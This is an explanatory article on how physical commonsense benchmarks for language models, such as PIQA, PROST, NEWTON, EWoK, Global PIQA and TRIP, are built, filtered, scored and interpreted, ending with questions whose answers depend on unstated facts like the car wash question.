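# Physical Commonsense Benchmarks for Language Models: How They Are Built, Scored and Read

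## Physical commonsense and the ways of testing it

Physical commonsense is everyday knowledge of objects' properties and uses, and of what happens when people handle them. It includes knowing that a glass may break if it falls, that a wet towel weighs more than a dry one, and that a rope can pull a cart but can't push it. Over the past decade, researchers have written benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, to test language models for this knowledge. Language models are the programs behind chatbots, and they learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. A model needs physical commonsense to give advice on cooking or repairs, or to steer a robot.

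Suppose someone drops a ball from one metre and then from two. One can ask which fall takes longer, how the falling time changes as the height increases, and how many seconds the one-metre fall takes. The first two questions have qualitative answers ("the fall from two metres" and "it gets longer"), which give a choice, an order or a direction of change but no magnitude. The third calls for a quantitative prediction, a number with a unit, in this case 0.45 seconds. Many people who would always answer the first two correctly would be far off on the third.

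In a benchmark, each such question becomes an item, which consists of the question, its answer options and its label. An item on the two falls might offer "from one metre" and "from two metres". The gold label, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, is "from two metres". The other option is a distractor, a wrong answer meant to seem plausible.

Asking a model several questions about the same ball also allows a check for internal consistency, which needs no gold label. A model's answers are internally consistent if they agree with one another, whether or not they are true. They are inconsistent if, for example, the model answers that a two-metre fall takes longer than a one-metre fall, but then gives 0.6 seconds for the two-metre fall and 0.8 seconds for the one-metre fall. Answers of 1 second for the one-metre fall and 1.4 seconds for the two-metre fall would be consistent, although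 both times are more than double the correct values.

A school exam question about a falling ball usually gives the height and the acceleration due to gravity and tells the student to ignore air resistance, so the student mostly has to pick the formula and do the algebra. Someone asked how long a mug takes to fall from a kitchen table to the floor also has to estimate the height of the table. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), makes a similar distinction. It defines physical commonsense as an intuitive understanding of how objects interact, including attributes such as size and weight, relations such as above and inside, simple laws such as gravity, and the uses that an object allows. Formal physics, in its account, also requires deduction over several steps, calculation and the correct use of physical laws. Skill at one is weak evidence of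 skill at the other, since a model can calculate well with given quantities and still have a poor idea of how high tables are. The survey describes the failures of language models on physical commonsense as fundamental, but the studies it cites for text-only questions date from 2021 to 2024, several generations of models ago.

### Why text may leave physics out

People seldom write down what everyone knows. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) named the resulting gap between the world and its description in text "reporting bias", and measured it with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web pages. Phrases such as "my head" or "her head" appeared almost 19 million times and the same phrases with "spleen" about 47,000 times, though people have one of each. "Murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", so a program that assumed things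 happen as often as text mentions them would wrongly conclude that murder is more common than breathing.

Gordon and Van Durme's explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers give as much information as the occasion needs and no more. Writers therefore leave out whatever readers can fill in. They also prefer what is interesting, which skews text further towards crashes, crimes and victories. Both habits leave physical knowledge badly underrepresented. Gordon and Van Durme list facts that are necessary for understanding yet missing from text, including that solid objects keep their shape and colour, that an object can't be in two places at once, and that you can't grab something out of reach. People learn these by handling things, often before they can talk, so they have no occasion to tell one another.

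The same paper also gives the best reason for doubting that text leaves out such facts. Writers reveal their expectations when they mention that something didn't happen. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that glasses usually do break, and "both my legs hurt" implies that people usually have two. A reader could learn a good deal from enough of these sentences that nobody had stated directly.

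Physical knowledge became a natural test case for models whose only experience is text, because much of it may go unwritten. In *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2020) asked whether a system could reliably answer questions about the physical world without experiencing it. Their example of a fact that goes unreported was that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow. Success would mean that much of this knowledge had been written down after all. Failure is harder to interpret, because it can result from a model's size or training as well as its lack of physical experience. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) still counts PIQA's two-option benchmark among four widely used tests of commonsense.

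*The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared models with human judgments of the colours of 521 common objects and concluded that reporting bias puts an inherent limit on text-only models. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models, PaLM and GPT-3, on typical colours. They found that these models had overcome the bias, at least where it arises from which words appear next to each other in text. "Inherent" was therefore too strong a word for this kind of fact. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) likewise associates poor results on physical and perceptual knowledge with an earlier generation of models, and cites evidence that models learn much perceptual knowledge from text alone.

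According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), impossible events hardly ever appear in text, so models rightly give them low probability. Unlikely events make news and are discussed at length, so models have more trouble telling them from likely ones. If the same holds for physical commonsense items, models should find it easier to reject a distractor that breaks the laws of nature than one that describes something merely unwise.

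Adding images to a model's training data doesn't automatically fill the gaps left by text. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied the captions used to train vision-language models, which take both images and text. Someone captioning a photograph of a boy throwing a ball won't add that the ball will fall, because that is too obvious. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in one web-scale collection expressed a spatial relation such as "left of" or "under". Open models scored on average 54 points below people on questions about space, time, counting and negation. More data, larger models and more languages did not produce these skills, but training on captions whose writers were told to include this kind of information did help.

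This looks like the opposite of the colour result, and Kamath and colleagues suggest why. Black shoes and a black horse share a visible colour, so a model can learn "black" from either and apply it to both, but "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. Their test covers four skills that are close to physical commonsense but not part of it, and its results are most convincing for open models such as OpenCLIP and LLaVA-1.5. The test is good evidence that size alone does not necessarily make up for a gap in the training data, but much weaker evidence about what the largest models of late 2026 know about everyday objects.

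### Early tests asked for comparisons

The first datasets of this kind predate chatbots. In *Are Elephants Bigger than Butterflies?*, Bagherinezhad, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2016) built a program that searched the web for phrases giving the sizes of objects, measured objects that appear together in photographs, and combined the two. The searches alone did poorly, partly because of reporting bias. People rarely write that a car is bigger than an orange, and earlier searches for the size of a car had turned up toy cars. On 486 pairs drawn from 41 objects, the combined method ordered the two objects correctly by size 83.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a method that used text alone and 50% for guessing.

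Their program estimated a spread of sizes for each kind of object, but the test graded only the order. They reasoned that a category has no single size, since cars run from minis to large SUVs, so they asked people "Which one is bigger?" and kept the pairs on which people agreed. Annotators could also answer "not obvious", as they did for a bird and a microscope, and the researchers dropped those pairs.

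Verb physics, an idea from 2017, is another way to learn physical facts that text leaves unstated. A sentence such as "she threw the stone" doesn't say that the thrower is larger and heavier than the stone, but the verb implies it. People describe their interactions with objects consistently enough that a program can use known objects to infer what a verb implies, and known verbs to infer how two objects compare. The results are again relative, such as larger or smaller, heavier or lighter.

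*oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) gave language models sentences such as "The size of an airplane is usually much ___ than the size of a house" and compared the probabilities they assigned to "larger" and "smaller" in the blank. RoBERTa-Large scored 84% with no training on the task, while four other models scored between 50% and 56%, where guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa-Large's errors were concentrated among objects of similar size. Some were contradictions that a consistency check would catch: depending on which object came first in the sentence, it rated a nail smaller than a pen or a pen smaller than a nail. The researchers used numerical sizes to sort the objects when building the questions, but the questions did not include those numbers.

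Other datasets contain questions about directions of change. *QuaRel* (Tafjord, Clark and colleagues, 2018) contains 2,771 short stories, each with two answer options. In one, a robot vacuum cleaner moves more slowly on the living room carpet than on the bedroom carpet, and the reader must say which carpet has more friction. The stories are based on a notation from qualitative reasoning, a branch of AI that goes back to the 1980s. In this notation, q+(a, b) means that b goes up when a goes up, and q−(a, b) means that b goes down when a goes up. The relation between friction and speed is q−(friction, speed). For a dropped ball, the relation is q+(height, falling time), and the notation does not specify how much longer the higher fall takes. Tafjord and colleagues contrast these stories with arithmetic story problems, where the reader can tell from the numbers in the text what to work on.

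Its successor, *QuaRTz* (2019), has 3,864 questions, some of which are flipped versions of others. For example, if one question is about more rain making the land wetter, its flipped version asks about less rain. Matching words between the question and a supporting sentence is then not enough to find the answer.

Comparisons were useful because people agree on the answers, nobody has to measure anything, and a program can do the grading. But they demand little of a model. One that correctly answers that a house is bigger than a table may still estimate the house's size at three metres or at three hundred, and none of these tests would show which.

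### Three ways of getting an answer

A language model gives every possible next token, a word or a piece of a word, a probability. Log-likelihood scoring uses these probabilities directly and takes as the model's choice the option to which it gives the highest probability, with no written answer. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, define the score of option $i$ as

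$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

where $x$ is the text before the option, $a_i^j$ is the option's $j$-th token and $a_i^{<j}$ stands for the tokens before it. The tester can place each full option after the question, in which case the model never sees the alternatives side by side. Or the tester can list all the options with letters and compare the probabilities of "A" and "B". Small models tend to do badly with the letters, apparently because they have not yet learned the format.

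Summing the log-probabilities of the tokens in a full option penalises longer options, since each further token lowers the sum. One correction is to divide the sum by the option's length. For example, if a 20-character option scores −12 and a 30-character option scores −15, the first has the higher raw score, but the second wins after division by length, with −0.50 against −0.60. Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the question, which removes the advantage of common phrases.

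Such choices can greatly affect how models rank. Qian and colleagues ranked six small Norwegian models under two reasonable set-ups and got largely opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.6. The set-ups differed in five ways, including the use of letters and the correction for length, so the reversal can't be attributed to any single choice.

In the second way, a written choice, the model writes its answer, often after some reasoning, and a program reads the letter from a closing line such as "Answer: B". This is the only practical form of multiple choice for many commercial models, because outsiders can't obtain their probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), for example, uses log-likelihood scoring for models with public weights and written answers for closed ones. A results table comparing open and closed models may therefore reflect differences in scoring procedure as well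 as differences between the models. The procedure can also vary for a single model. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) uses log-likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions when the model answers at once, a written letter when it reasons first, and a final number for arithmetic problems. Papers also use the term "log-likelihood" differently. In *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), it means the probability of the correct answer alone, with no rival options.

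The third way is to ask for a free numerical answer. The model sees no options and has to produce the value itself, which is harder than choosing. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave a modest-sized model the same competition mathematics problems with and without options, and it scored markedly higher with them. Question by question, the multiple-choice results agreed poorly with the grades for free answers, at 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had picked the right option for a problem it could not solve without options.

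Such a comparison is easier in mathematics, where simple rules can determine whether two expressions are equal, than for physical quantities such as the time a ball takes to fall. If the reference answer is 0.45 seconds, an exact match would fail a model that wrote "about half a second", and a grader that ignored units would pass one that wrote 0.45 minutes. Anyone grading free-form numerical answers about the physical world has to decide how much error to accept.

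## Writing the questions

Reporting bias affects the people who write test questions as well as the text that models learn from. When Bisk and colleagues began PIQA, they asked annotators, the people they paid to write and check items, to name a task and a tool for it. The annotators kept choosing forks and knives from the kitchen, or hammers and drills from the garage. They rarely thought of shower curtains or sidewalk chalk, though an ordinary home contains hundreds of such objects. A test made from those answers would have covered the same few facts repeatedly.

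### Goals, solutions and tricks

Bisk and colleagues gave each annotator a link to a page on instructables.com, where people post instructions for tasks such as cooking and car repair. The pages came from six categories: costume, outside, craft, home, food and workshop. Annotators glanced through the page for ideas, without having to summarise it, and then wrote two items of their own. The pages steered them towards unusual uses of familiar things, such as making a backpack out of duct tape.

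Each item had three parts. The goal was a result that someone wanted to achieve, and the solution was what the annotator would tell that person to do. The trick, used as the distractor, was a similar instruction that sounded reasonable but would go wrong. The guidelines ruled out obvious tricks, such as replacing cooking oil with motor oil. They also required the goal to make sense to someone who had never seen the page.

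In one item, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow. One option is to blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band, and the other is to do the same with a trash bag. In another item, the goal is to find a small object lost on a carpet. One option is to put a solid seal on the end of a vacuum cleaner and turn it on, and the other is to use a hair net instead. The net works because it lets air through but stops the object.

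To qualify as writers, candidates had to tell well-made pairs of goals and solutions from pairs that left too much out, and get more than 80% right. Other annotators then checked the finished items in batches of several thousand. Bisk and colleagues discarded the items on which the checkers disagreed and dropped annotators who often disagreed with the rest. This also removed items that were correct but needed specialist knowledge, such as woodworking terms, which few people would call commonsense.

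The dataset has more than 16,000 items for training, about 2,000 for development and about 3,000 for testing. Correct and incorrect solutions both average 21 words, and at least 85% of the words in either kind also occur in the other, so length and vocabulary alone are weak clues to the right answer. In roughly 60% of the items, the two options differ by only one or two words. These items are the easiest to interpret because the changed words show what knowledge the answer depends on.

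### Filtering out items with giveaways

People who write many wrong answers fall into habits. PIQA's annotators sometimes wrote a wrong answer by adding a negation or changing a number, and a model trained on thousands of their items can learn to avoid options containing "not". Such a pattern is called an artifact, and it lets a model predict the label without any knowledge of physics. Because nobody can list all the artifacts in a dataset beforehand, Bisk and colleagues used an algorithm called AFLite, which looks for items with predictable labels without having to identify what makes them predictable.

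The algorithm comes from Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, who had collected 53,000 questions about which of two people or things a sentence refers to. They first trained a language model on 6,000 of the questions and set those aside for good. With this model they turned each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises a text. They then trained 64 linear classifiers, very simple programs that add up the numbers with different weights and guess which option is correct. Each classifier learned from a random 10,000 questions and guessed the labels of the rest. A question's score is the share of these guesses that were right:

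$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{\text{correct guesses for question } e}{\text{all guesses for question } e}$$

Each of the 47,000 questions falls outside the training samples of about 50 of the 64 classifiers. If 45 of those 50 predict its label correctly, it scores 0.90, and something in the embedding must be correlated with the label. If 26 do, it scores 0.52, barely better than chance. In each round, the program removes up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions that score at least 0.75, then trains new classifiers on what is left. It stops when a round removes fewer than 500. Sakaguchi and colleagues ended up with 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the 47,000. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes this repeated removal as a greedy method, chosen because it takes little compute.

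In one of the removed questions, a monkey loved some balls and ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting, and the model had to work out which toys "them" meant. "Exciting" and "loved" are both pleasant words, so a program can answer "balls" by matching them. No single word predicts the label, and a simpler filter that Sakaguchi and colleagues tried, based on how often each word goes with each label, mostly missed the pattern. They measured the distance between the embeddings of questions with different labels, where zero means complete overlap. It was 2.53 before filtering, 2.42 after the word-based filter and 0.12 after AFLite.

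For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 items and used its embeddings to filter the rest. They then tested three models of the time, after training them further on PIQA's training items. BERT got 66.8% of the test items right, OpenAI's first GPT model 69.2% and RoBERTa 77.1%. Guessing gives 50%, and people scored about 95%. These scores are now only of historical interest, but they show a side effect of the filter. BERT usually beat GPT on other benchmarks but came last on this one, which Bisk and colleagues attributed to having built the set to be hard for BERT. Filtering with one model's embeddings penalises that model most, which makes the ranking unreliable. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raises the same concern.

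AFLite also cannot distinguish artifacts from knowledge. The model that supplies the embeddings has already trained on the task, so an item may look predictable because the model has learned something true about cooking or glue. AFLite removes such items along with the flawed ones, which makes the test harder than everyday physical knowledge really is. Its classifiers may also miss patterns that a stronger model later finds.

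Because many of the options were nearly identical, Bisk and colleagues could break down RoBERTa's accuracy by the word that differed. It was right 90% of the time when that word was "spoon", 75% for "water" and 66% for "freeze". For "before", "after", "top" and "bottom", its accuracy was close to chance. One item it got wrong was about removing strawberry stems with a straw, which works if you push from the bottom of the fruit, not the top. Bisk and colleagues suggest that spoons are easy because few other things can do a spoon's job, whereas water has so many uses that a model must know what goes wrong with each substitute.

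### Templates and ratings

PIQA covers so many objects and situations that a low score gives little idea of what a model lacks. *PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) tests only ten concepts, such as mass, height and whether a thing rolls, stacks or breaks. Its questions are built from 14 templates, which are sentences with slots for objects. In one question, a glass, a pillow, a coin and a pen fall from a balcony, and the model has to pick the one most likely to break. *PROST* has no training items from which a model could learn the question writers' habits.

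A program generated 18,736 questions from the templates, but most of them test the same few facts. For breakability, the program had five fragile objects and five sturdy ones. It combined each fragile object with every ordered choice of three sturdy ones, put the fragile object in each of the four positions, and then did the reverse for "least likely to break". That makes 5 × 60 × 4 × 2 = 2,400 questions about ten objects, and a model that can identify the fragile objects among the ten can answer all of them. The program did the same for five other properties, and the six together account for 14,400 of the questions.

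The repetition does help expose guessing by position. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that the T5 models were right 52% of the time when the correct object came first in the list and 2% when it came third. Replacing "most" with "least" changed accuracy by almost 18 points on average. Among models without special training in answering questions, the best averaged 31.8% across all ten concepts, compared with 25% for guessing.

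Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues took these results as support for the view that models need physical experience, but the evidence doesn't quite show that. A model that favours the first or last object in a list would score low because of the format, whatever it knew about glass. They also trained a question-answering model on PIQA and found that this lowered its PROST score. If both benchmarks measured mainly physical knowledge, training on one should improve the score on the other, or at least not lower it. The researchers suspect that the model learned PIQA's format, style and vocabulary more than anything about objects.

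Templates can cover far more objects if someone first collects the facts about them. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) did this for the NEWTON benchmark in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Physical Reasoning?* They paired some 700 household objects with eight attributes, including brittleness, softness, sharpness and stiffness, and had at least four people rate each pair on a three-point scale. They kept a pair only if at least three-quarters of its raters agreed on one of the two extremes. That left 2,800 pairs, about half of the total, which a program turned into 160,000 questions.

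The questions come in three tracks. In the first, the model rates a single object on the scale that people used. In the second, it compares objects on a named attribute, for example by judging whether one is more brittle than another. In the third, the question describes a situation without naming the attribute. For example, someone packing a backpack wants to know which of four objects to put at the bottom, and the right choice is the stiff object that doesn't break easily. GPT-4 scored 49.7% on the first track, where people scored 84.4%, but it scored 73.9% on the second and 87.7% on the third.

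The scoring of the first track partly explains why a model does worst on what looks like the simplest question. Wang and colleagues count the answers that match the majority of raters and weight each by how many raters agreed. A model that always sided with the majority would therefore score only about 84%, the average agreement among the raters. The gap of 35 points is measured from that ceiling, and it is large. But rating also requires a model to use the scale as the raters did. GPT-4 scored 76.5% on brittleness but 8% on stiffness, where "high" means that the object easily bears more than 10 kg. It may have misjudged the objects or merely drawn the line between "moderate" and "high" elsewhere. The backpack question doesn't depend on where that line falls, because only the order of the four objects matters.

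A mistake in a template affects every question generated from it. GPT-4's lowest score in the third track, 50.8%, was on questions about a robot that sorts objects by tossing them into bins. The model has to choose which object to remove, but the published template selects one with low brittleness and high elasticity, which is the one that should stay. If the labels follow the template as printed, many of the GPT-4 answers marked wrong could be right.

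### Minimal pairs

Sakaguchi and colleagues collected their questions in pairs, following an older test. In that test's well-known example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it's too large, or because it's too small, and the changed word determines whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Two nearly identical texts with opposite answers are called a minimal pair. A model that always chooses "trophy" gets one question right and the other wrong.

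*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* goes further and pairs both halves of each item. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, and Ali turns left in one context and right in the other. The two target sentences put the piano to the right of Ali and to the left of Ali. With $C_1$ and $C_2$ for the contexts and $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the targets that match them, a model gets full marks if

$$P(T_1 \mid C_1) > P(T_1 \mid C_2) \quad \text{and} \quad P(T_2 \mid C_2) > P(T_2 \mid C_1)$$

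and half a point if only one of these holds. Each comparison is between two probabilities of the same sentence. If a model finds "left" a likelier word than "right", or short sentences likelier than long ones, this affects both sides equally and cancels out. A model that ignores the context gets 50%.

Each item also belongs to a named concept, such as left and right or rolling and sliding, within one of 11 domains. A wrong answer therefore points to a specific concept, whereas in PIQA it points to something specific only when the options happen to differ by a word. Of 20 open models tested in 2024, the best scored 0.80 on the 4,374 items, against 0.95 for people. Spatial relations were the hardest domain for the models, which averaged 0.62, while people scored 0.96.

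The dataset has five versions, which use the same templates with different names, objects and places. Left and right mean the same thing for a piano as for a crate, but two models' scores varied by 0.07 between versions, while people's scores varied by 0.02. A lead of a few points on one version may be due to the choice of nouns. Swapping nouns can also spoil an item. One template assumes that a person can't see an object inside a container. This works for small things in closed boxes, but the template also produced an item with a cooler inside a car, where the person might see it through the windows.

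The half-point rule can be misleading when a model rates sentences instead of comparing probabilities. Many models gave every sentence the same rating on a scale from 1 to 5, which earns 50% under the rule. When the researchers counted ties as errors, the best model's score in this set-up fell to 59%, and the score of one model that had done reasonably well by log-likelihood fell to 2%.

Minimal pairs can also be used to study how a model works inside. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used pairs such as a calm lake, which reflects sunlight, and ploughed earth, which absorbs it, to find the model's neurons whose activity matters most for the answer. They then replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on the opposite version of the problem. This cut accuracy by 16 points on other physical reasoning tasks and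 by about 4 on language, logic and social tasks. The method depends on questions that models can mostly answer, and the six open models averaged 81% on the physical tasks beforehand.

### Writing in other languages

All these benchmarks are in English, and their questions reflect life in English-speaking countries. Translating an English test is the easy way to test other languages, but it keeps the English-speaking world's food and tools and can break the questions. For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote items from scratch instead. One part of the benchmark has 100 two-option items in each of 136 language varieties, and about 60% of these involve local dishes, customs or other culturally specific things. The other part has 103 four-option questions, written to be as free of local references as possible and translated into 131 varieties. Native speakers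 corrected the translations.

The corrections show how much physical description varies between languages. At least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for "dissolve" and "melt", so the organisers had to drop a question about sugar that depended on the difference. Ekpeye, a language of Nigeria, has no words for north, south, east and west, so two more questions had to be dropped from its set. In Urhobo, which has three native colour terms, the translator adapted loan words for blue and yellow.

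Some groups tried using language models to write the items, mostly with poor results. The two groups that reported figures discarded more than three-quarters of the output, and others complained that the items were easy or generic. Many human contributors submitted items that weren't strictly about physical commonsense, and the organisers widened the scope to commonsense in general. A score on the first part therefore also reflects knowledge of festivals and manners.

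Several commercial models from early 2026 averaged over 90% on both parts, but scores varied widely between languages. On the translated questions, the best open model, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 88% for European languages and 61% for those of sub-Saharan Africa. Even the best commercial system scored 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best. No model scored above 33% on the translated questions in Ekpeye, where guessing gives 25%. The physics is the same in every translation, so the errors there come mainly from failing to understand the language.

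Items written from scratch are harder to compare across languages, since the Lingala items may not be as difficult as the Danish ones. The best result in Lingala was 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones. This difference might reflect a gap in cultural knowledge or harder questions. Each language also has only 100 items. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$, so a five-point difference between two languages could easily be due to chance.

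### Stories with an explanation to check

In all the designs described so far, a model can be right for a bad reason and still get credit. *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (Storks, Gao and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test called TRIP that also grades the reason. It consists of pairs of short stories that differ in one sentence. In one pair, Ann sits in a chair, unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil and opens a book. Then she either writes in the book or hears the telephone ring.

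The model must choose the plausible story, identify the two sentences that conflict in the other one, and give the physical states behind the conflict. Here, unplugging the telephone leaves it without power, and it needs power to ring. Annotators labelled such states before and after each sentence, using a fixed list of 20 attributes, for a total of 36,600 labels. Storks and colleagues required every replacement sentence to be plausible by itself. This rules out "Tom ate the spoon", which a model can reject without reading the rest of the story.

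Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picks the plausible story. Consistency is the share in which it also finds the conflicting sentences, and verifiability is the share in which it does both and gets the physical states right. Each score can therefore be at most as high as the one before it. Consistency here means agreement with the gold labels, not internal consistency. In 2021, the best models reached 78% accuracy, but they also got the sentences and states right in at most 11% of the examples.

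Two years later, Zhang, Storks and colleagues (2023), in *From Heuristic to Analytic*, raised the three scores to 94.3%, 75.4% and 41.1%. Their model picked the story first, then the sentences, and then the states, and at each step they deleted the text that no longer mattered. Even so, fewer than half of its correct choices came with a complete explanation. Zhang and colleagues regard such a gap as a sign of incoherent reasoning. The gap is a warning, but verifiability is also a strict measure, because every state that the model asserts in the conflicting sentences has to be correct. One unnecessary mistake about the pencil can make the explanation fail even when the account of the telephone is correct.

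The design has since travelled from English to Italian and on to Basque. For *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026) translated 356 Italian stories into standard Basque by hand and had a language model adapt them to the Western dialect. Their models judged one story at a time instead of choosing between two. The two strongest were Llama-3.1-70B and Latxa-3.1-70B, which has extra training on Basque:

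| Language | Model | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Verifiability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Llama | 87.6 | 65.3 | 36.4 |
| Italian | Latxa | 86.0 | 60.3 | 40.2 |
| Standard Basque | Llama | 84.8 | 47.7 | 26.8 |
| Standard Basque | Latxa | 81.5 | 48.1 | 30.5 |
| Western Basque | Llama | 74.2 | 35.6 | 17.6 |
| Western Basque | Latxa | 80.3 | 46.9 | 28.0 |

The standard Basque set contains 239 implausible stories. Latxa recognised 195 of them as implausible, found the conflicting sentences in 115 and named the right physical state in 73. The accuracy figures look better than they are because two-thirds of all the stories are implausible, so answering "implausible" every time would score 67%. Six of the eight models tested scored lower than that in standard Basque.

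Latxa's score fell much less than Llama's in the dialect, which Bengoetxea and colleagues credit to its Basque training. But a Latxa model wrote the dialect version, so the text may also have favored Latxa. A linguist who checked the adaptation found a few invented words, such as "totame" for tomato. The tested models are open ones from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

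Some of the implausible stories change one sentence, so that water in a running microwave gets cold. Others swap two sentences, so that George puts a glass in the microwave and only then fills it with water. All models did worse at explaining the swapped stories, and Latxa's verifiability in standard Basque was 18% for these and 44% for the others. This finding is useful because the order of events often matters in real tasks. But the George example is not clearly implausible, because he could have poured the water from a jug.

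### What one two-option item can show

One right answer to a two-option item is weak evidence that a model knows a fact, since a model that guesses is right half the time. If we start out thinking it equally likely that the model knows the fact and that it has to guess, one right answer raises the probability that it knows from 1/2 to 2/3. Five right answers to independently written items about the same fact raise it to 32/33. PROST's 2,400 questions about breakable things are far from independent, so this calculation doesn't apply to them.

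The same reasoning gives a correction for guessing on a whole test. If a model can answer a share $k$ of the items and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is $s = k + (1-k)/2$, so $k = 2s - 1$. By this formula, RoBERTa's 77.1% on PIQA would mean that it could answer 54% of the items without guessing. The formula is crude, because models often have partial knowledge or systematically prefer the wrong option, but 54% gives a better idea than 77% of how much physical commonsense RoBERTa lacked.

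A model that reliably chooses the trash bag over the tin can has only ranked two containers. It might do so because it represents bags as flexible, because "bag" and "pillow" often occur together, or because the tip was in its training data. EWoK's paired contexts help rule out the second reason, and new combinations of objects help rule out the third. The item doesn't test whether the model would suggest a bag unprompted or detect a hole in it. A choice between two containers also can't test whether the model can predict how much air the pillow needs.

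Wrong answers are ambiguous too. One PIQA item is about getting all the clocks in a house to show the right time. In one option, someone reads a sundial and shouts the time to a helper who adjusts the clocks. In the other, the owner replaces every wind-up clock with a digital one. Both would work. Bisk and colleagues count such items as tests of convenience, but the question gives no information about cost, effort or whether the owner is fond of the old clocks, so a model can lose the point without being wrong about how clocks work.

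## Deciding what a question may leave unstated

The item about the clocks has no clear answer because its writer left out what new clocks cost and how much trouble the sundial is. All everyday questions leave something out, though. Someone who asks whether a dropped glass will break seldom gives the height of the fall, the hardness of the floor or the thickness of the glass. An implicit property is a physical fact that the answer depends on but the question does not state. A question that listed every such fact would be very long, and it would be a worse test, because supplying the missing facts is a large part of having common sense.

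People often fill in an unstated fact the same way. If a question says that a glass fell in a kitchen, for example, they assume that the floor is hard and that the glass fell from about the height of a hand or a table. Omitting such a fact makes an item harder but still fair. If people would imagine different things and the answer depends on which, the item has no right answer, and its gold label records only what the writer imagined.

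### Which drink cools first?

Suppose you make a hot tea and a hot coffee at the same time and leave them on the kitchen table. Which cools first? Both are almost entirely water, so knowing which is tea and which is coffee isn't enough to tell. The answer depends on how much of each there is, what cup it is in and whether the cup has a lid.

Newton's law of cooling gives a rough idea of the differences. It treats the heat that a drink loses each second as proportional to the difference in temperature between the drink and the room. In a room at 20 °C, a drink that starts at 80 °C reaches 60 °C after

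$$t = \frac{mc}{L}\,\ln\frac{80-20}{60-20}$$

seconds. Here $m$ is the mass of the drink in kilograms, and $c$ is 4,190 joules, the heat that a kilogram of water gives up as it cools by one degree. $L$ is the number of joules that the drink loses each second for every degree of difference. Plausible values of $L$ are 0.5 for an open mug, 0.4 for a small open cup, 0.2 for the small cup with a lid and 0.05 for an insulated flask.

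| Tea (250 g) | Coffee (125 g) | Tea reaches 60 °C after | Coffee reaches 60 °C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mug | Small open cup | 14 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Open mug | Small cup with a lid | 14 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Insulated flask | Small cup with a lid | over 2 hours | 18 minutes |

Putting a lid on the coffee reverses the answer about which drink cools first, and moving the tea into a flask reverses it again. A model that answers "the coffee" may have assumed an espresso, and one that answers "the tea" may have assumed the coffee was in a takeaway cup with a lid, so neither answer shows that the model misunderstands how drinks cool.

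The writer could state the amounts and the cups, but then the model no longer has to think of lids. Another way is to offer "not enough information" as an option, which tests whether the model recognizes that a fact is missing. A third is to choose nouns that imply the missing facts, such as "an espresso and a large mug of tea". A fact can be more or less open, and the writer is badly placed to judge how open it is, having already pictured the scene. It is safer to ask several people the question and see whether they agree, although annotators can also disagree for other reasons.

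### The car wash question

The best-known item with an unstated fact dates from February 2026. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), it began with a Mastodon post by Kévin (@knowmadd). He told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four answered "walk", which would leave him at the car wash without his car. The question doesn't state that the car is at home, or that the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned, but most people would take both for granted.

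Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked 53 models the question for the AI company Opper. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 11 models chose "drive". In ten further attempts, five models chose it every time (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models) and 33 never did. In a control group of 10,000 people, 71.5% chose "drive".

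Most of the wrong answers came with arguments about short distances and fuel, but some right answers had bad reasons. Sonar, a model from Perplexity, chose "drive" on the first attempt, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. On the ten later attempts it gave the same argument but chose "walk". A correct choice on this item therefore doesn't show that the model took the car into account.

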